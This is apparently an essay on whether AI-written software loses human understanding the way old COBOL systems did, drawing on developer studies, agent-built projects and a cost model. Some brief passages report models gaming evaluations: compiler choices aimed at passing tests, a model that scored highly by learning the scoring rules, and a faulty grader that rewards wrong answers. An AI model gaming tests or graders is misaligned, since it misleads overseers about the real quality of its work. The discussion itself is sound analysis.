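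Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that had no access to their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt most of the program themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own program, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain line changed.

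The agent users built more complete games in less time, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They recognised this and still preferred the agent.

Next, all the students had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, this time without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, because they started from more complete programs. When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first versions were equally good, the former agent users did worse. The raw result is the relevant one for a manager who wants a small program extended once, but the adjusted result is closer to ordinary maintenance, where the program already works and the only question is whether somebody can change it. The adjusted result is less certain, however, because chatbot users who finished a good first version may have been unusually able in ways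 the researchers' background quiz did not measure.

Among the agent users, those with shorter programs and fewer comments understood their code better. The result for comments is surprising because Xia and colleagues found that missing or inadequate comments often slowed professional developers down. Generated comments may only repeat what the code does. Some students said that comments showed them where to add a feature, but one of them added that the code as a whole was still hard to understand because they had not fully reviewed it.

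Oertel and colleagues report that a 2026 experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues, with 21 participants, found no major difference in comprehension between people working with and without AI. But participants who let the AI steer their work did well only while they had it, and struggled with comprehension and with applying what they had learned to other tasks. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) cite only the second result, which makes the experiment's findings sound more alarming than they were. The two results are compatible if other participants used AI in ways that helped them learn. An experiment with 21 people could also easily miss an average gap in comprehension as small as the one in the fault-finding study.

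In another small experiment, Qiao and colleagues asked 15 people to modify an existing program. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, improved their performance but not their comprehension. Those who often checked its work understood the program much better.

### Reports from working developers

In the three larger experiments, people answered questions about code or a library they had worked with shortly before. Ahmad followed 207 students for longer, through 621 diary entries over an eight-week project divided into two-week rounds. Some students pasted a whole screen layout into ChatGPT, described the change they wanted and used the result. This worked until they had to change the code in a later round, when one student found even its simplest syntax hard to understand. Ahmad describes how these problems arose but doesn't count how often they did.

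*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) observed 14 developers in Bangladesh as they built a small web application with their own AI tools. Midway through each session, the researchers asked the developer to explain, fix or change part of the new program. Developers who had written the critical code, or had deliberately read what the agent produced, went straight to the right file, while three others could not find it.

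Two developers who had typed almost none of their code were just as quick. Their teams gave the agent a shared file of instructions that made it organise every program in the same familiar way. This is encouraging because a team can write such a file once and use it on every project. But while developers can use a familiar structure to work out where a rule is likely to be, they can't learn from it why the organisation adopted the rule.

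Latif and colleagues also surveyed 116 people, mostly software engineers. A quarter said they thoroughly read every line of generated code before running it. About one in nine of those with up to seven years of programming experience said they did, compared with about half of those with more. One developer the researchers observed accepted code he doubted because rejecting it would have wasted tokens he had already paid for.

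In the same survey, 93% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them that they then did not understand. The figure does not show how often this happened, because a developer who had the experience once counts the same as one who has it every day. The researchers sought only people who already used AI assistants and recruited them through professional networks and Facebook groups, so the percentages do not describe programmers in general.

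*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from large companies. It draws on interviews with 20 people at 12 organisations, held between February and May 2026. All 20 built AI agents for software work, 18 used such agents every day, and 15 worked at large technology companies. The researchers found them through personal contacts, conferences, LinkedIn and referrals. The researchers then surveyed 80 other builders of agents, 55 of them through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies.

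These people know the tools unusually well and have reasons to praise them, which makes their admissions somewhat more credible. One had submitted more than 100,000 lines in six months without writing any by hand. Another said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, which nobody could read, and that "people have started to give up." A third described an organisation where AI-generated code had grown from about 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month. At that rate, the organisation would generate as many lines in about ten weeks as the Social Security Administration had in its central systems in 1997.

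Some developers responded by handing maintenance back to the AI. When a bug appeared in code they could not follow, they asked an agent to diagnose and repair it, then ran regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works. About 54% of survey respondents rated this approach effective, the lowest share for any of the 12 practices in the survey. Lyu and colleagues point out that the team still does not understand the code and becomes more dependent on AI.

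One interviewee proposed keeping the specifications and tests and regenerating the code when needed. About 67% of respondents thought this would be effective. AI has made Naur's advice to start afresh much easier to follow, but someone still has to preserve the business rules outside the code. Interviewees said much of what they needed to know about a project had never been written down, and they had to ask colleagues for it.

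Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources published between February 2025 and September 2026, including 58 articles by practitioners and 11 from companies or vendors. Like Naur, the writers describe a loss of understanding that stays hidden until somebody has to change the software. They report harder debugging, developers who avoid parts of a system they no longer trust, and a few overworked colleagues who still know how everything fits together.

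The review is a good guide to what worried developers are saying, but it doesn't measure how common the worry is. The researchers searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding", so a team that used AI for a year without trouble would rarely appear. The number of articles also peaked in March 2026, a month after Storey, a co-author of the review, published a widely read post on cognitive debt. Many of the writers were responding to that post, so the 76 sources are not all independent evidence of the problem. The researchers deliberately give no frequencies for this kind of evidence.

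### A compiler and a product written by agents

In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each described a large program that AI agents had written almost entirely. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000, or about 20 cents a line. The Social Security Administration's Year 2000 programme, which only checked and repaired dates, had cost about $1.37 a line.

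The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the collections Carlini tried. Carlini mainly designed the tests and the environment the agents worked in. When all the agents got stuck on the same fault while building Linux, Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, to build most of the files, so that each agent could look for faults in a different part.

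Changes became harder as the program grew. Near the end, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones, so Carlini introduced automatic tests that blocked any change that broke working code. Even then, Carlini could not remove several of the compiler's limitations, because new features and fixes kept breaking existing features. For example, the compiler still needed GCC for a small part of the code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs.

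This resembles the student team that Storey saw stall in its eighth week, except that no human team had ever understood the compiler. Nobody tested whether a person who knew the code well could have made the changes that the agents could not.

A compiler is an unusually favourable case because the C language has a published standard, thousands of tests already exist, and doubtful results can be checked against GCC. A benefits office has none of these for a new rule. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, examined the code and likened it to a competent textbook design, though he thought some choices were aimed at passing tests. An expert could therefore understand the program without having helped to write it, much as the two developers in Bangladesh could understand code in their team's usual style.

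OpenAI's program was closer to ordinary business software. A team of three engineers, later seven, built an internal product in five months under a rule that no human would write any of the code. By the end, the project had about a million lines, including tests, documentation and tools, and the team had accepted about 1,500 sets of changes. OpenAI estimated that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long.

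The engineers could not have read all of this code carefully. A million lines in five months is between 1,300 and 3,100 lines per engineer per working day, depending on whether the team had seven members or three. The Social Security Administration had allowed its programmers a day for every 400 lines when they were only looking for dates. OpenAI's engineers did not have to review changes, and agents took over most of the reviewing. The engineers decided what to build, wrote down the design and set rules about which parts of the program could depend on which others, and automatic checks enforced those rules. The team kept its design documents alongside the code because an agent could not use a decision that existed only in a chat thread or in somebody's head.

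People used the product every day while it kept changing, which shows that the agents could maintain it for at least five months. The agents copied patterns in the code, including bad ones, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. The engineers later wrote down their standards and had agents regularly look for violations and propose fixes. This kept the code orderly, but OpenAI did not test how well its engineers understood it, and acknowledged that it did not know how the structure would hold up over several years.

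### Ways of keeping understanding

Many teams now try to preserve understanding during development instead of recovering it later. Tavantzis and colleagues describe one arrangement in which developers must explain a change before it becomes part of the program, including what it does, how it could fail and why they chose that approach. In one version, an agent quizzes the developer and blocks the change until the answers are satisfactory. Other teams limit each change to what a person can review in one sitting. Another proposal is a quarterly audit in which a team picks AI-written files that people often modify and checks whether two engineers can explain each one.

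Ordinary code review does not always serve this purpose. Tavantzis and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 42% of review comments contained suggestions without explanation. They also advise against using comprehension scores to judge individuals, who would then have a reason to hide what they do not know.

Some evidence suggests that closer review helps. In the website experiment, the seven agent users who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions about their code, while the six who let the agent's changes go through automatically averaged 62%. But the seven had also scored higher on the background quiz, and they still averaged less than students who wrote most of their own code. In the survey of Bangladeshi developers, those who read code carefully reported fewer subtle bugs in the code they had accepted, although conscientious developers may simply be better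 at both reading code and avoiding bugs.

Asking the AI to explain its code has had mixed results. Among the developers learning Trio, it was associated with high scores. In the website experiment, the six students who asked the agent for explanations averaged 64%, about the same as those who pasted in the task description. Perhaps they asked because they were already lost, or asked too rarely for it to help, since such requests made up less than 5% of all prompts. Storey warns that generated documentation can make a team seem to understand code that it doesn't. She recommends having developers walk their colleagues through code they did not write, which soon reveals the parts nobody can explain.

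Rewriting generated code by hand is slower, but the reason for doing it is clearer. One student in Ahmad's study did this before adding any AI code to the project. The fault-finding experiment somewhat supports this practice, because people understood code better when they had written it themselves. But retyping an existing solution may teach less than devising one, and it uses up some of the time the AI saved.

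Tests and design records preserve different information. Suppose an agent rewrites the invented benefits program. A test can check that a claimant born in 1934 goes through the pension offset and one born in 1935 does not. A design record can name the law that set the year. If the legislature changes that law, the test will keep passing even though the rule in the code is now wrong, but the record would lead somebody to the right line of code.

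Tests catch accidental changes in behaviour well, as Carlini found, but they show little about what people know. In the fault-finding experiment, the researchers had tested both the self-written and the generated programs before planting any faults, and participants still understood the generated ones less well. The evidence for design records is weaker. Sas and colleagues gave their agent recovered documents, which made no significant difference to its test results. No one has yet tested whether records written at the time of a decision help people maintain AI-written software.

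Tavantzis and colleagues leave testing all these practices to future research. A convincing trial would randomly assign some teams to explain every change before accepting it, then give all the teams the same urgent request six months later and measure how long they took and what they broke. It should also count the hours spent on explanations, since they could exceed the hours saved on repairs.

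No study has yet followed an AI-built system for decades, because agents capable of writing whole programs only became common in 2025. Ahmad's students worked for eight weeks and OpenAI's team had worked for five months, while New Jersey's benefits system had been running for more than 40 years when Congress changed the rules.

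## Whether the COBOL precedents apply to AI-built systems

No AI-built system is old enough to show how hard it is to change one after decades of use, so people who want to predict this argue from older software. Set out in full, the argument from precedent has four premises:

1. While a system works, the people who understand it leave or forget, and nobody replaces what they knew.
2. Something outside the organisation eventually forces a change.
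3. Regaining the understanding at that point costs more than keeping it would have.
4. Systems that AI builds will follow the same course.

If all four are true, owners of AI-built systems should pay now to keep people who understand them.

The first premise is often, but not always, true. New Jersey kept no formal record of changes to its unemployment programs, while the Social Security Administration kept programmers who knew its code well.

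In *Code is a liability (not an asset)*, published on Pluralistic, the writer Cory Doctorow argues that code wears out because the world around it changes, which is hard to dispute. His examples are the Year 2000 fault and another due in 2038. Older versions of the Unix operating system count the seconds since the start of 1970 in a 32-bit number, which can hold about 2.1 billion seconds, or 68 years. In January 2038 the count turns negative and the date becomes 1901. AI-written programs will have the same problem wherever they exchange times with old systems in that format.

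The third premise has the least evidence, because nobody measured what keeping the understanding would have cost. In the middle estimate for the Year 2000 repairs, losing it cost the United States about $11 billion. Spread over the 20 years before 2000, that is $550 million a year, enough to employ about 3,100 programmers at QSM's labour rate. Keeping the understanding would have been cheaper only if fewer than about 3,100 people could have done it for every company and government office in the country. That seems unlikely, but this comparison counts only the savings on date repairs. People who understand a system also make ordinary changes faster, and those savings should be counted too.

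### Authors who draw the comparison and authors who reject it

*The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (Anderson, Parker and Tan, 2025) makes the comparison most directly. It describes both the undocumented COBOL in banks and the two-digit year as technical debt, and likens using AI-generated code to borrowing "at a much higher interest rate".

Of the two precedents, only the undocumented COBOL is a case of lost understanding. The two-digit year was a shortcut that programmers understood, and organisations would have had to repair it even with perfect records. Part of the case against AI is also out of date, because agents now routinely search whole code bases. An engineer had told Anderson and colleagues that AI could not see a company's code base and so could not follow its conventions.

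Doctorow calls AI-written code asbestos that later generations will have to dig out of the walls. He argues that engineers have to think about the systems before, after and beside their own, and that AI cannot take in enough context to do this. The second claim is too strong, because an agent with access to all the benefits office's programs could trace CLAIM-FILE to the cheque program, although it could not find a program at another agency that reads the same file. Doctorow does not object to isolated code that runs once. *Vibe code is legacy code*, a post by the coding platform Val Town, makes the same exception, counting code that people generate without reading as legacy code only "if you have to maintain it".

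The main objection is to the third premise. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) holds that old systems stayed in place because understanding them cost more than rewriting them, and that AI "flips that equation". If recovering that understanding is now cheap, an owner can let it lapse and recover it when necessary. Although Anthropic sells the tool it recommends for this, it still leaves people to supply the knowledge of regulations and decide whether the tests are sufficient. The Wall Street Journal reports that many people at the top AI labs see AI as the way to evaluate and improve AI-written code.

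One developer whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed expected programmers to stop checking AI-generated code, just as most of them eventually stopped checking the machine code that compilers produced. The comparison works well for a task with an exact specification. But a compiler starts from source code that has a defined meaning and that people still read, while a request in English has gaps that the model fills with guesses.

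Seemann (2026) takes neither side in *Does code quality still matter*. If people stop reading code, long blocks and obscure names may not matter. But models may have limits of their own, and code that is hard for a model to change could be impossible for a person to troubleshoot. Seemann admits this is mostly speculation.

### The cases side by side

| | Year 2000 repairs | State unemployment systems in 2020 | AI-built systems |
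|---|---|---|---|
| Who once understood the system | Its programmers, some of them still on the staff | Programmers who had mostly left, and a few who remained | Perhaps nobody |
| What forced the change | The calendar | A surge in claims and a new federal law | New laws, security flaws, changes in other software, withdrawn models |
| Whether the date was known | Yes, decades ahead | No | Sometimes |
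| Who could repair it | Staff, contractors and suppliers | A few staff, contractors and rehired retirees | Any capable model, if someone can check its work |
| What failed | Very little | Websites and the handling of unusual claims, while most of the COBOL kept running | No comparable case yet |

The Year 2000 repairs and the COBOL failures of 2020 differ from each other about as much as either differs from the case of AI-built systems, so anyone who cites both as warnings has to say which one the next forced change will resemble. A new law or a security flaw would resemble 2020 because, unlike the Year 2000 deadline, neither comes with a date that an owner can plan for.

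### Rules that nobody chose

When New Jersey ran short of people in 2020, it rehired retirees. An organisation whose code was written by AI agents may have no former staff who know it. It would then have to build an understanding of the system for the first time, which is a larger job than refreshing an old one.

In its early years, though, an AI-built system is easier to rescue than old COBOL, because whoever asked for the program usually still works at the organization and knows what it is for. With old COBOL, the reasons behind the code have often been lost, and a model cannot easily supply them. The AI-built system loses this advantage when the people who requested it leave, unless they have written the reasons down.

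AI-built systems can also contain rules that no person chose, whereas a rule in an old COBOL program nearly always had some reason behind it, even if it was a bad one. Lyu and colleagues found that agents can turn a vague request into a large amount of plausible code before the developer has decided what the program should do. Suppose the benefits office asks an agent to "treat older claimants as pensioners", and the agent picks 1935 as the cut-off year. A maintainer who later looks for the law behind that number won't find one, because the agent chose it without one.

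Owners of AI-built systems are less likely to be surprised by how little they understand them. Some developers accept code knowing that they don't understand it, and one told Lyu and colleagues that the code contained a "landmine" that might eventually explode. Organisations preparing for the Year 2000 often discovered how little they knew about their systems only when they began their inventories.

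### Maintainers that last about a year

A model can translate a COBOL program for a few dollars, and the system's owner can run a hundred copies of the model at once. No state could have hired COBOL programmers that quickly in April 2020. But models don't stay available for long. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company gives at least 60 days' notice before withdrawing publicly released models, and that it withdrew Claude Opus 4.1 a year after its release and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months. At that rate, a system that ran for 40 years would need more than 30 models in succession to maintain it.

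Losing a model matters less than losing a programmer, because the model's successor can read the same files and begin from the same place. But anything the model worked out during a session is lost unless someone saved it. According to one of the articles that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed, an engineer who leaves at least remembers the work and has notes and old messages, while none of these remain after a session ends.

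Software that calls a model while it runs is more exposed to suppliers' changes. Lyu and colleagues heard of systems that got better or worse when the supplier updated the model, even though the team had changed nothing. Suppliers also change the interface. The version that Anthropic introduced in October 2026 rejects three settings that older programs could use. These systems have to be changed about once a year, which is a nuisance but also regularly tests whether anybody can still modify them. New Jersey had no such deadline for its mainframe programs and put off replacing them for two decades.

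A supplier can also withdraw a model from every customer at once. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company had to disable both for everybody. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that general access to one of them, Fable 5, had returned by 1 July. Customers could use Anthropic's other models in the meantime, so the episode is only mild evidence of danger. An owner worried about this can keep a copy of a model on its own hardware, as Oertel and colleagues did for their experiment, and a supplier cannot withdraw that copy.

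A more serious weakness is that different agents can make the same mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and the versions vote on each result so that the others can outvote one team's mistake. Agents make it easier to produce many versions, but the method works well only if the versions fail in different places. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages. The failures were concentrated in a few bugs that recurred across seemingly different programs, and most of the errors came from weaknesses in the specification.

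A second model is a poor check on the first when the code depends on a condition that nobody wrote down. Human teams working from the same bad specification also make the same mistakes, but in the 1990s programmers at different organisations mostly made different errors. Thousands of organisations might now ask the same model for the same urgent repair and all get the same faulty fix.

### Better tests and faster growth

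Many AI-built systems start with records that old COBOL systems never had. For example, there is no transcript of the meeting that produced the 35 in the benefits program. Carlini's compiler, by contrast, came with tests that blocked harmful changes, and OpenAI's engineers kept their design documents beside the code. Teams can also save the conversations in which they told the agent what they wanted, and some already extract design decisions from them, according to Tavantzis and colleagues.

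But tests go out of date like any other record. Lyu and colleagues found that teams judged agents by existing tests, even when those tests were outdated and rejected a better solution. An owner who no longer knows why a test is there can't tell whether a failure comes from an error in the new code or in the test.

These systems also grow much faster. One organisation in the study by Lyu and colleagues expected to generate code at 45 times its earlier rate. Some of the growth is duplicated code. Anderson and colleagues cite a GitClear analysis that found eight times as many duplicated blocks of code in 2024 as in 2020. One developer in the interviews found the same thousand lines in two places, next to an unused function.

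Repetition of this kind would have greatly added to the work of the Year 2000 teams, who had to find every copy of a date calculation. It may matter less now. Seemann suggests that duplicates could be harmless if a model can reliably find them all and change them in the same way. LeadDev describes an encouraging example of such work, in which Airbnb engineers moved about 3,500 tests from one testing tool to another, treating the job as an assembly line. This approach would suit a date repair, where the correct result is easy to state, better than a new eligibility rule, where somebody first has to decide how the rule applies to unusual cases.

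### When the owner cannot check the repair

Suppose the legislature extends the pension offset to everyone born before 1940, and a manager at the benefits office asks an agent to make the change. The agent reports success, and every test passes. The office understands its system only if someone there would have noticed had the change been wrong.

If a benefits specialist can say beforehand what ten different claimants should receive, the office can check the new payments without reading any code. The office knows what the system should do and why, though not what else the change might have broken. If nobody can say what the ten should receive, the office has changed the system without recovering any understanding of it. The change may well be correct, but in avoiding the delay the office has taken on a risk of damage it cannot estimate.

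An organization that relies on AI to maintain its system is like the customers Naur described, who kept having to call the maker's installers. This can work for years, as long as the supplier remains available and mistakes become visible.

*Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, a programmer's blog post, points out that even if a second agent reviews the first, somebody still has to specify exactly what the system should do. The post also argues against simply regenerating the software, because people come to depend on everything a program visibly does, including details that nobody promised, such as the order of items in a file. The cheque program depends in this way on the position of the payment in CLAIM-FILE. A regenerated program also lacks the old one's record of surviving real use.

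Replacing a whole system at once can be very expensive when it goes wrong, whoever writes the code. Fortune mentions that a regulator fined the British bank TSB more than $60 million over a failed move to a new platform, which left thousands of customers unable to make online payments for weeks.

### Software that trains or tests other AI

Developers already use AI agents to build other AI agents. Lyu and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that its agent Claude Code had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's code base as of May 2026. Some of the software used to build AI grades a model's answers during training, and an error in that software has consequences that neither COBOL episode had.

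A grader could check a model's benefit calculations against the invented COBOL program with the three-digit payment field. If a claimant is owed $1,050, the program drops the leading digit and gives $50. The grader then marks $1,050 as wrong and $50 as right, so training pushes the model towards the wrong answer. A claimant who received $50 would complain within days, but nobody complains about the wrong grade, and the model's rising score looks like progress.

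Fixing a faulty grader does not fix a model that has already learned from it. Somebody has to retrain the model and check any software it has written in the meantime. In New Jersey, by contrast, a fault in the mainframe programs did not affect the programmers' abilities.

Waiting for software to fail before fixing it is reasonable only when the failures are visible. There is some evidence that failures in training and testing software can go unnoticed in practice. One interviewee had seen a model score highly and still produce terrible results because it had learned the scoring rules. The people who own this software therefore have a stronger reason to understand it than the owner of a billing system does, because billing failures are easier to see.

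### A break-even rule

Whether it is worth paying to keep understanding depends on how likely the owner is to need it and how much it would cost to recover. The extra cost is worth paying if

```
K < p × R / (1 + r)^t
```

where K is the cost now, p is the chance of a forced change, R is the recovery cost that the owner would avoid, r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until the change.

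Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping good records and one well-informed engineer costs an extra $0.5 million now. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance of a forced change in ten years, and that understanding the system would then save $4 million. The expected saving is $1.2 million, which is worth $0.74 million today when discounted at 5% a year. This is more than the $0.5 million cost, so the owner should pay. If AI makes recovering lost understanding ten times cheaper, the saving is worth only $0.07 million today and the owner should not pay.

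| Assumption | Cost avoided | Most that is worth paying now |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $4 million | $0.74 million |
| AI makes recovery four times cheaper | $1 million | $0.18 million |
| AI makes recovery ten times cheaper | $0.4 million | $0.07 million |
| Ten times cheaper, and the change is certain | $0.4 million | $0.25 million |
| Ten times cheaper, but understanding also prevents $3 million of harm | $3.4 million | $0.63 million |

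The owner breaks even when the avoided cost falls by a third, to about $2.7 million, so a tenfold fall is more than enough to reverse the decision. Anthropic's promise of modernisation in "quarters instead of years" suggests roughly a fourfold fall, if the promise is credible.

The last row of the table is the best argument for still paying to understand the system. Cheaper recovery does not compensate people for late or wrong payments, and an office that understands its system can avoid some of that harm. But an agency that considers only its own budget will ignore that harm and spend too little.

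The rule also makes some past neglect look more sensible. VentureBeat's *IBM’s $40B stock wipeout is built on a misconception* quotes Gartner analyst Matt Brasier as saying that modernising COBOL has long been technically possible but costs a lot and returns little. An organisation that left its old system alone for that reason may have been right.

AI can lower K as well as R, for example by drafting records that a person then corrects. If both fall tenfold, keeping the understanding costs $0.05 million and is worth $0.07 million, so keeping it is worthwhile again.

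The calculation should also treat different kinds of knowledge separately. A model can work out later, with little effort, what a piece of code does, but the reasons behind it may be permanently lost, as Storey warns. Suppose it costs $100 of somebody's time to write down the reason for a rule on the day they make it. With the same 30% chance, ten years and 5% rate, the note pays for itself if finding the reason later would cost more than about $540.
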